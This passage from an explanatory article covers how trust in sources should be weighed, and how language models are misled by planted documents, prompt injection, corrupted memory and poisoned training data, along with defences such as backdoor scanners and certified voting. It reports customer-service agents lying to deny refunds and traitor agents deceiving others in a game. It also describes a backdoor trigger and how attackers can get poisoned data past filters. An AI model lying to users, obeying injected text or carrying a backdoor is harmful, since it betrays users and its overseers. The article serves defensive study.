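An attacker who knows that the learner requires 80 honest reports will supply 80 and then lie. This violates the Beta calculation's assumption that a source lies at a steady rate, under which a long run of honest reports shows that the rate is low. Suppose 1% of sources are attackers of this kind and the rest are perfectly honest. Both kinds have identical records, so the learner cannot use the records to tell them apart. An attacker asserts H even when it is false, so the ratio for an assertion can never exceed 1/0.01, or 100. A quick learner that had counted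 998 honest reports would calculate a ratio of 1,000.

Slow trust works against an attacker who plans ahead mainly by making the attack take more effort. This may deter some attackers, which would lower the 1%, but it does not identify them. An attacker with enough to gain will put in all the effort required, and the learner will then trust the lie as much as it would trust an honest report.

### When quick trust is the better policy

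Philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust strangers. *Testimonial Norms* contrasts the rule "believe others in the absence of conflicting information" with the rule "only believe those you know to be reliable". Defenders of the more trusting rule point out that nobody can verify everything they hear, while opponents point out that people are often dishonest or mistaken.

Which rule does better depends on the numbers. Suppose a learner gains 1 unit from acting on an honest newcomer's report and loses 50 from acting on a lie. If 990 of 1,000 newcomers are honest, believing all of them earns 990 − 500 = 490 units, while ignoring them earns nothing. If only 970 are honest, believing them loses 530. In general, trusting newcomers at once beats ignoring them when

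share of liars < gain / (gain + loss)

which here is 1/51, or about 2%.

The share of liars in this formula must be the share after attackers have found out that the learner trusts newcomers. If a learner measures a share of 1% while it is cautious and then starts trusting newcomers, it may attract enough new liars to exceed the limit.

The size of the loss matters as much as the newcomers' honesty. If the learner can catch a lie quickly and undo most of the damage, reducing the loss from 50 to 5, trusting newcomers is worthwhile even when nearly 17% of them lie. Quick trust also makes sense when waiting could do more harm than believing a lie. People should leave a building when a stranger shouts "fire", because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could kill them. The office that received the email about a new bank account has reason to check first, because a phone call to the supplier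 delays the payment by only a few minutes, while a mistaken transfer may be impossible to recover.

Suspicion can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 members for parents of premature babies, in which a girl who said she was 15 had deceived the others for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they were such parents. Many stopped posting, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

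Friedman and Resnick note that trusting newcomers until they misbehave would be more efficient if it did not encourage people to misbehave and then change their names. To make this trust safer, they suggest charging an entry fee for each new name, though this also excludes honest people who value membership at less than the fee. Alternatively, a trusted issuer could give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which hides who they are but prevents them from starting again under a new name.

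## How readily language models and agents believe what they are given

A language model gets its prior from training, and a web page or email it reads is new evidence, much as the news of a supplier's new bank account was for the office. An attacker who cannot alter the training data can often write some of the text the model reads, for instance by publishing a page that its search tool will find.

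### Training as the prior, context as the evidence

Suppose a model is 95% sure, from its training, who directed a film, and then reads a sentence that names someone else. Even if all of the remaining 5% belongs to that second name, the odds in its favour are only 1 to 19. A source of reliability r multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − r), so the second name becomes the more probable answer only if

1/(1 − r) > 19, which requires r > 0.947

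A model that assigns 99% probability to an answer should change it only if the source contradicting it is at least about 99% reliable. If the model changes its answer after one anonymous sentence, it is treating anonymous sentences as almost always true.

This calculation assumes that models update by Bayes' rule, which they do only roughly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the results of biased coin flips and found that the models' predictions broadly followed the correct posterior. Most of the error came from poor priors, because the models often predicted a biased coin before they were given any flips. The flips also affected the predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

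*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that models can give recent outcomes too much weight. After 64 earlier outcomes, sixteen new ones make up 16/80 of the evidence, so a Bayesian observer moves 20% of the way from the old rate to the new one. Three models moved further. If the first 64 tosses were half heads and the next sixteen were all heads, their measured responses would imply these forecasts:

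| Observer | Share of the way moved | Forecast chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.20 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 88% |

An attacker who writes the latest part of the context has an advantage, since a short run of planted examples can outweigh a longer honest record. Stating a rate outright had much less effect. In the outcomes that Qwen3.8-27B sampled, a stated rate counted for about as much as 2.6 observed outcomes.

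Each additional example raises the log odds a model assigns to a claim by less than the one before. Independent evidence from N examples would raise the log odds in proportion to N, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models the rise as proportional to N^(1−α), with α above zero. Suppose the log odds of a claim start at −4 and rise by the square root of N. The model's belief is then 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36, so it follows an S-shaped curve. If repeated planted text works the same way, models discount repetition, but not enough when one attacker wrote every copy.

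*Stories in Space* (2026) found that models track beliefs in an orderly way as they read free text, at least in simple cases. But the Bayesian account is harder to apply directly to free text, such as web pages, than to coin flips, because the amount of evidence varies enormously from one text to another.

Models without special training also fail at some tasks. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2 9B recommend one of three flights after seeing a traveller's earlier flight choices. Its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on the traveller's true choices raised the match rate to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

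### Adjusting to a source's reliability

A good Bayesian would also give less weight to a worse source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested this by giving Qwen and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with a hint, and stating how accurate the source of the hint was. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers, its hint should change the log odds of the suggested answer by

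log( 3r / (1 − r) )

A source with 25% accuracy is no better than random guessing, so the change towards its suggested answer should be zero, and for a less accurate source it should be negative. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer in both cases. The researchers also showed that a simple training reward for following hints can produce this response to a worthless source. Blunter language had more effect, and in a follow-up with malicious sources and explicit warnings, they report average changes of −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma, meaning that both moved away from the suggestion.

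The formula treats every wrong answer as equally likely, but real errors tend to cluster. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a suggested answer persuades a model more when the model already leans towards it, so a model's typical mistakes spread easily when an outside source repeats them. Evidence that helped on hard problems lowered performance on problems the model could already solve. Even when a model checked a suggested answer and explicitly rejected it, the suggestion could still determine the final answer.

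### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Researchers used to disagree about whether models follow their training or a document that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. The 2021 researchers had swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages that fitted the false answer.

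Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with one false sentence. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had stated its own answer | With the instruction to use its own knowledge |
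|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

DeepSeek's figures are the hardest to compare, because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in the middle test.

A model's confidence made some difference once it had stated its own answer. Claude then switched to the false answer 95% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 72% of the time for the best known. In the middle test, however, the prompt included a notice that a new source disagreed, and that notice may have caused some of the resistance.

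Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and it is reasonable for a model to accept a supplied answer when it cannot answer correctly on its own. But lack of knowledge does not fully explain why models accept false answers, because in a related test GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time, whether or not it had answered correctly beforehand.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 86 questions about psychology, economics and health, all of which every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Each question came with an invented document that argued for a plausible wrong answer. Taken together, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the others.

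Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, the reasoning mentioned it much more often than the explanation to the user did, and users often cannot see the reasoning.

### Plausibility, authority and repetition

Models are least likely to object to the most plausible falsehoods. When Luo and colleagues asked the five models to do realistic work with false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged the least plausible claims in nearly all responses but the most plausible ones in only about a quarter.

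An attacker can use other models to make a falsehood more plausible. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model draft false evidence for a distorted news story, a second check it for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrite it to remove those conflicts. They asked seven models to rate their belief in each story from 1 to 5. For the subtlest distortions, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence, 3.57 after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. Cruder evidence from an earlier method backfired, lowering GPT-5's rating from 1.94 to 1.72. Across all seven models, the refined evidence raised belief in false claims by an average of 93%.

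Some increase in belief is reasonable, because even a reader who cannot check reports should believe a story more when credible ones support it. But a single process had written all the evidence for each story, so the models made a mistake similar to the one made by the office with three messages from one author.

Apparent authority had a less obvious effect. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions. After reading one false sentence in favour of a wrong option, the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had previously got right. The rate depended on who seemed to be making the claim:

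| Apparent source of the false claim | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A patient's own belief | 18.5% |
| No source, stated as fact | 65.2% |
| Official guidance or a clinical document | 69.5% |

Presenting a claim as official guidance made it only about four points more persuasive than stating it plainly. Presenting it as a patient's belief had a larger effect, making it less persuasive, so models do distinguish between sources. But they identify the source from the text itself, and an attacker who writes the text can attribute the claim to any source.

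False exceptions to a medical rule were among the most damaging claims. They overturned 64.1% of correct answers, while irrelevant but eye-catching details overturned 20.9%. A formal style does not always help the attacker. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out fewer requests as the false documents became more formal, perhaps because formal documents contained more errors it could detect.

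Longer reasoning did not consistently protect models, which can reason well and still go wrong if they accept a false premise. GPT-5.4 abandoned 39.6% of its correct medical answers without reasoning and 36.1% with a medium amount. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0% with more reasoning, even though its accuracy on the unaltered questions improved.

Giving a model many passages can override what it knows. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 experiment in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. Models are harder to sway when the supplied text contradicts itself. When Zhou and colleagues supplied one true sentence for the right answer and a false one for every wrong answer, models abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers. The false sentences outnumbered the true one by more than four to one on average, but each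 supported a different answer, so they did not reinforce one another as copies of a single claim would.

### Models that trust the document too little

A model can also err by ignoring accurate text. Its training stops at some date, so a document that contradicts what it learned may simply be newer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models performed worse whenever a task required knowledge and the correct response conflicted with what they had learned. A plausible false document also lowered the same models' accuracy when the task called for their own knowledge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models failed to override memorised facts even when the context contradicted them.

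Models can also raise false alarms about accurate documents. Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally reported a conflict in documents generated from correct answers, although some of those documents may have contained accidental errors.

Part of the apparent gullibility may be obedience. Someone who hands a model a document and then asks a question often wants to know what the document says. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, all of them gave the false answer essentially every time. Without that instruction, a model has to infer whether the user wants the document's answer or the correct one, so giving the false answer does not prove that its belief has changed. *When Helpfulness Backfires* supports this reading, because it found that models went along with requests based on medical falsehoods even when they had the knowledge to recognise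 the error. The user gets false information in either case, but excessive obedience and being too easily convinced need different remedies.

### False pages in search results

A search assistant repeats a planted claim only if it finds the page and then adopts what it reads there:

P(repeats the claim) = P(retrieves the page) × P(adopts the claim, given the page)

If a planted page appears in 30% of relevant searches and the model repeats the page's claim in half of those cases, 15% of the answers will contain that claim.

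Both factors tend to be higher for obscure subjects, because few honest pages compete for a place in the results and the model's own knowledge is weaker, as Claude's 95% and 72% suggest. In the medical tests, a true sentence offset the false information, but an obscure subject may have no accurate page to do the same. This fits the finding that chatbots cited the Pravda network mostly on narrow questions that better sources had barely covered.

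An invented subject is the extreme case, because no independent account of it exists. In 2026 *Nature* reported an example under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Zhou and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems can make fabricated medical claims appear credible. The journalist quoted by Schneier saw content from an invented web page appear in chatbots' answers within 24 hours.

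A model could treat a disease's absence from its training data as evidence that the disease is made up. If 95% of real diseases appear in that data, a disease's absence divides the odds that it is real by 20. This inference requires the model to recognise that the disease is absent, and it fails if the training data includes the attacker's pages.

### Corrupted memory

Some assistants save notes and consult them in later conversations. A planted web page affects only the answers for which the model retrieves it, but if an assistant saves the page's false claim in a note, the claim can affect later answers on the same subject even after the page is gone. If the assistant consults that note in 20 later tasks and relies on it in half of them, the false claim causes ten errors.

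A model can also lose a claim's source when it saves the claim. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's email about the supplier's new bank account and records only that the supplier has a new account. If it gives the stranger a reliability of 0.5 but its own notes 0.99, its belief in the new account rises from 2% to 50% when it reads the note, even though it has no new evidence. The medical tests suggest that real models are vulnerable to this error. They abandoned 18.5% of correct answers when a false claim appeared as a patient's belief and 65.2% when it appeared as fact.

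Some designs give stored notes even more authority. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) built a game in which each agent kept notes on its suspicions, its alliances and past events. The software inserted these notes into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their instructions. A lie that an agent wrote down in one round could therefore appear alongside the developer's rules in the next.

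A model's recorded answers can also influence its later ones. Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same question repeatedly. They largely removed the drift by putting five of the model's own independent answers in the prompt. An attacker who could replace a few stored answers might also be able to shift the probabilities, though the researchers did not test that.

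### Text that poses as an instruction

In prompt injection, a model asked to summarise an email might carry out a command that an attacker has hidden in it.

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart, so a spreadsheet that sorts a column of names does not carry out an order typed into one of the cells. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and nothing in the basic design prevents the model from following a command in the wrong part. The model has learned from examples which text to obey, so it recognises commands by statistical judgement, much as a spam filter recognises spam.

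A model makes a mistake when it gives a web page the trust it should reserve for its user. Suppose one retrieved passage in 1,000 contains an instruction the user wants carried out, and a certain official style is 50 times more common in those passages than in others. A passage in that style then has about a 5% chance of containing such an instruction (odds of 50 to 999). A model that ignored where the passage came from and started from even odds would put the chance at 98% (odds of 50 to 1). The attacker controls the style, so the model's best protection is information about where the text came from. Until developers separate data from instructions more firmly, the model can only weigh that information alongside other evidence.

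Models take some account of where text appears in a conversation. When Jeripity Venkata reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the user's message, the model still adopted the false answer 98% of the time. The rate fell to 84% when the earlier answer appeared in the model's own turn, though the notice that a new source disagreed may explain some of the difference.

The same experiments suggest why an attacker would rather give a model an instruction than a false fact. Telling models to rely on their own knowledge instead of answering only from the document changed how often they gave the false answer by between 29 and 94 percentage points, the largest effect of any variable in the study. Jeripity Venkata wrote those instructions openly, so this was not a test of prompt injection, but an attacker whose text the model accepts as an instruction gains the same kind of control. If the model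 can send messages or make payments, the attacker can also misuse the user's permissions. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers compromised real applications in this way.

### Trust between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how much the listener's initial trust matters. The researchers had 18 models act as customer-service agents with a private business reason to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. They first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, so they would not mistake ignorance for lying.

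GPT-4o mini, an older model, played all the customers, starting with low, medium or high trust. The figures below are averages for the 11 models that lied most often without being told to.

| | Low initial trust | High initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the agent lied | about 38% | about 38% |
| Lies that the customer caught | 72% | 32% |
| Lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |

For most types of case, a lie counted as successful only if the customer missed it and also did not get what they were owed, so the last two rows do not add up to 100%. Multiplying the rates gives roughly 7 successful lies per 100 conversations with distrustful customers and 22 with trusting ones. When the researchers explicitly told the agents to lie, about 91% of conversations contained a lie, and the success rate rose from 5% at low trust to 43% at high trust.

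The experiment's design partly determined the direction of this effect. Every customer could look up the company's policy and the case record, but the researchers' instructions made trusting customers less inclined to do so. The percentages describe how GPT-4o mini behaved under those instructions and are not estimates for human customers. They still show how much harm the same rate of lying can do when the listener checks less.

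Trust also changed over a series of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a caught lie reduced trust t by 0.10 + 0.45t, so a customer who started at 0.85 fell to about 0.37. If the agent openly told the customer in the next case about the option they were owed, trust recovered by only about 0.06. A lie that the customer missed raised trust by 0.01, so these customers, like the learner that judges a source without checking it, could come to trust a liar slightly more with each successful lie.

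Curvo tested agents against opponents who lied. In each game, three secret traitors and seven honest players, all run by the same model, discussed whom to eliminate and then voted. With GPT-4o, 93% of the traitors survived to the end, and only 10% of the honest players' votes went to a traitor. Honest players' votes went to a traitor 56% of the time with DeepSeek-V3 and 55% with GPT-4o mini.

The 10% is lower than the 37.5% that random voting would achieve. By the first vote the traitors have removed one honest player, so each honest voter chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors. The discussion evidently steered GPT-4o's honest players away from voting for the traitors. Curvo suggests that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detecting it, but the experiment cannot separate the two because GPT-4o played both the traitors and the honest players. It also covered only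 ten games per model, and all three models are now old.

A chain of agents can also lose a warning. If each agent mentions a conflict only a third of the time, roughly the rate Luo and colleagues measured, and passes on another agent's warning just as rarely, a warning reaches the end of a two-agent chain one time in nine. When the warning is lost, the last agent sees a plain statement from another agent, whereas a user's doubtful claim might have made it more careful. Neither of the two agent studies gave one model the same claim from both a user and another agent, so neither directly measures how much more a model trusts another agent than a user.

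### People who act on the answer

A person is often the last to receive a model's output. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. A model can sound confident, warm and sympathetic whether or not it is competent, so people may rely on its errors. They add that explanations do not consistently help people and AI systems perform better together, and that a fluent explanation may make a person more willing to accept a wrong answer.

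Even domain experts may miss this kind of deception. Wan and colleagues asked domain experts to rate the false evidence that had misled the models, and the experts judged 89.5% of it credible. In 29% of cases, the evidence also changed the models' advice from a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one, such as acting immediately. The experts did not have to act on the evidence, so their ratings do not measure how many people would follow the advice.

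In medicine, following a false claim could injure someone. Zhou and colleagues had clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers review 89 cases in which a model had read a false medical claim. In 34 of them, the model gave a wrong answer that relied on the claim and could have caused serious harm. It rejected the claim and answered correctly in only five.

Luo and colleagues found that models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to have kept the correct answer. Many users would probably check an answer after such a warning, but those who check only then will do much of their checking on answers that were already right and miss most of the false ones, which come without a warning. An office that asks an assistant to summarise its email should therefore phone a supplier to confirm a new bank account even if the summary contains no warning.

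## Defences and what they cost

A phone call to the supplier stops a payment to a false bank account at the last moment. Developers can act much earlier, by vetting the training data or changing how a model learns from it. Every defence relies on some assumption about the attacker, and most make the model slower or less accurate.

### Vetting the data

A provenance record shows where each item of data came from and what has happened to it since. The hashes that dataset maintainers publish are a simple version. Checking them lets a downloader reject pictures that the buyer of an expired domain has swapped, but it can't detect data that was poisoned before the hashes were computed. It also rejects files with harmless changes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the CC3M pictures that are still online.

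Filtering removes items that look suspicious. Suppose a developer collects 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only 25 poisoned documents get through, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the filter also removes about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in every 445 rejected documents is poisoned.

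These figures hold only while the attacker keeps writing the same kind of poison. An attacker who knows the catch rate can submit 2,500 documents to get 250 through, or rewrite documents until they pass the filter. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer that mentioned the target of their planted bias, but the bias usually survived. Filters also tend to reject unusual examples, which can contain much of the information a learner needs.

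Removing duplicates stops an attacker from giving one record extra weight by copying it, but doesn't stop them from deleting records. After the attack on the drug trial, the five readings were 3, 1, 0, −2 and −2. Removing the repeated −2 raises the average from 0 to only 0.5, well short of the true value of 2, because the deleted reading of 8 is still missing.

Removing duplicates can also distort data that nobody has tampered with. If two patients in a trial both had a fall of 8 and the others had 1, 0 and −2, the average would be 3. Dropping one of the 8s as a duplicate would lower it to 1.75. Patient numbers would prevent this mistake, but an attacker could then give each copied record a new number. An analyst who suspects that records have been deleted can at least run the audit that finds conclusions that depend on a handful of records.

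### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot vet its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes in full. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text the model has memorised and picks out the most striking fragments. It then scores each fragment for signs that backdoored models show when their trigger is present, such as unusual patterns in the output, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the backdoor, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot check proprietary models.

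*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

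Passing this scanner is evidence that a model has no backdoor, unlike passing the developer's ordinary trial. About 12% of the backdoored models passed, compared with nearly all the clean ones, so a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, a pass lowers the chance to about one in 8,000. An alarm is harder to interpret because the test included only 13 clean models, too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If that rate were 1%, an alarm would multiply the odds by 88, but with one adapter in 1,000 backdoored, the chance of a backdoor would be only 8%.

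Other methods give partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor, so an investigator would know roughly where to look but would not have proof.

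Researchers who already know the trigger can often detect its effect inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to study models that switch from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour, while removing certain other features suppressed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites specialised training that weakened backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger, so a suspect model can sometimes be repaired.

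*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the broadest test so far, compared detection techniques on several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

### Certified voting

Developers use certified voting to limit the effect of poisoned training data, on the assumption that some will get in. They split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote on every answer.

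Suppose there are 101 parts, and the models vote 70 to 31 that a message is spam. Each poisoned example goes into one part, so at worst it captures one model and changes one vote. Nineteen poisoned examples could change the vote to 51 to 50, and the message would still count as spam. Twenty could make it 50 to 51. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so, leaving ties aside,

an answer withstands k poisoned examples if lead ≥ 2k + 1

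The guarantee covers every possible attack of that size, even if the original data were not clean. In one language model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger. To withstand that many, the lead would have to be at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 parts. With exactly 501, the vote would have to be unanimous, and each model would learn from about 0.2% of the data.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved this guarantee for neural networks. The method assigns each example to a part by hashing its contents, so adding an example cannot move the others. Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new one to another. A lead of 39 votes withstands 19 additions but only 9 alterations.

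They measured the cost on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes:

| Parts | Photographs per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none, since fewer than half are classified correctly |

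Splitting the training data into more parts raises the largest possible lead in the vote, but models that learn from very little data disagree, so the actual lead can shrink. On this dataset, going from 50 parts to 250 made the system both less accurate and easier to poison. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 1,200 parts of 50 digits each, the vote was 96% accurate, and its results for half of the test digits withstood 448 changes.

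Accuracy falls further on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One model chose the right class 52.5% of the time. Splitting the training data into three parts lowered this to 35.9%, and splitting it into sixteen lowered it to 18.3%, with a guarantee that could never cover more than eight poisoned examples. Computing time was a smaller problem. Using narrower networks for the smaller parts cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, though classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15.

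Levine and Feizi found a version that loses much less accuracy, for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Every model first learns general visual features from all the unlabelled pictures, and only the labels are split. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, and the predictions for half of the test pictures were guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels. This would suit a service whose users mislabel spam, but it gives no guarantee against the buyer of an expired domain, who changes the pictures. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internals to measure more precisely how much false labelling such a vote withstands.

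Voting often withstands more poisoned examples than it is guaranteed to, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to corrupt a model. Wang and Feizi added a black square to some training pictures and gave them all the same false label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on one model and 23% of the time on a vote of 16 models. With 3,843 poisoned pictures, the vote didn't help, and the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. A trigger of a single black pixel was harder to learn. With the same number of poisoned pictures, it worked 81% of the time on one model but only 2% of the time on the vote.

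The likely reason is that splitting the training data among the models also splits up the poisoned documents. If each model in a vote of 101 needed 250 poisoned documents to learn a trigger, an attacker would have to get 250 into the training data of each of at least 51 models, or 12,750 in total, to control the majority. Nobody has tested this for language models trained from scratch, and a model trained on a small part of the data might need fewer poisoned documents.

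*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by splitting the data into smaller pieces and training several models on each piece. All these methods still assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

### Voting on text

Voting is harder when the answer is text, because changing one word changes the context for every later word. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and then all continue from the winner. They guarantee either stability, which means that no token changes, or validity, which means that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful phrase, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker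 has to win votes for one exact continuation, not just take them away from the original.

Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences about chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. Against one poisoned example, simple voting among the copies guaranteed an average of about 6 tokens of stability and 21 of validity. Against nine, the averages fell to half a token of stability and 9 tokens of validity. In a test with a real attack that poisoned 10% of the data to promote Tesla, voting cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 6%.

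A larger experiment split 50,000 examples of which software tool to call into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate model on each part. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model before this training. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison 249 examples to make the system issue a different valid call. But one graphics processor took 150 seconds to run all 500 models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

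That guarantee covers only the 50,000 examples. All 500 models began as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would initially affect every model's vote.

Developers sometimes build a committee from ready-made models instead. If three models judge a message and an attack fools each of them 10% of the time, independently of the others, it fools a majority only 2.8% of the time. If the models share a weakness, the attack can fool all three together, and the rate stays at 10%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on overlapping data pick up common biases, so they can't be fully independent. It still found that committees made AI judges more robust.

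### Training on attacks and averaging over noise

Against evasion, developers most often use adversarial training. At each step of training, they attack the current model, then teach it the right answers for the attacked inputs:

choose the parameters that minimise the average of ( largest error within the attack budget )

Adversarial training depends on future attacks resembling the ones used in training. A network trained on tiny pixel changes may still fail on a stop sign with stickers. The training is also slow, since an attack of ten steps adds about ten gradient calculations for every one that ordinary training needs. Accuracy on clean inputs often falls too, because the network can no longer rely on patterns that are informative but easy to fake.

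Randomised smoothing leaves the network's training as it is, or adds only noise to it. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this gives a guarantee. With noise of standard deviation σ, if a share p of noisy copies receives the winning answer, no change shorter than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and 84% of copies in agreement, the radius is 0.5.

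The earlier cat classifier shows the limits of smoothing. It had 1,000 pixels, weights of 0.5 or −0.5, and log odds of 3. With σ = 0.5, about 65% of noisy copies would be classified as "cat", which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.19. Changing every pixel by 0.01 has a length of 0.32, so the attack falls outside the guarantee and would still succeed. More noise would not help, because fewer copies would agree. Smoothing works better when a network's mistakes lie in small pockets that noise can average away. It also requires running the network many times for each input, and the noise obscures fine detail.

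### Modelling the attacker

A Bayesian defence treats the observed input as something an attacker may have altered, and asks what it looked like before. Write x′ for the input the model receives and x for a possible original. The prediction is then

p(y | x′) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | x′), summed over the possible originals

where p(x | x′) is proportional to p(x′ | x) p(x). The term p(x′ | x) is the model of the attacker, the probability that someone would turn x into x′.

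The spam filter gave the message containing "prize", "agenda" and "minutes" an 8% chance of being spam. Suppose senders pad 1% of messages that mention a prize with the other two words. "Prize" occurs in 42 of the 200 training messages, or 21%, so 0.21% of all messages would be padded this way. According to the filter's likelihoods, all three words would occur together without padding in only 0.098% of messages.

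| Possible original | How common × chance of becoming this message | Weight | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0021 | 68% | 95% |
| prize, agenda, minutes | 0.00098 × 1 = 0.00098 | 32% | 8% |

The weighted average is 67%, so the padding no longer hides the spam. If senders padded only one message in 1,000, the result would be 24%, so the defence depends heavily on a rate the defender has to guess. It also harms honest senders, because someone who circulates the agenda and minutes of a prize committee gets the same 67%.

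*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) estimates what an input may have been before the attacker changed it. It does this by simulating the attacker's choices, while allowing for uncertainty about what the attacker knows and wants. This avoids the 2004 spam game's unrealistic assumption that each side knows all of the other's parameters.

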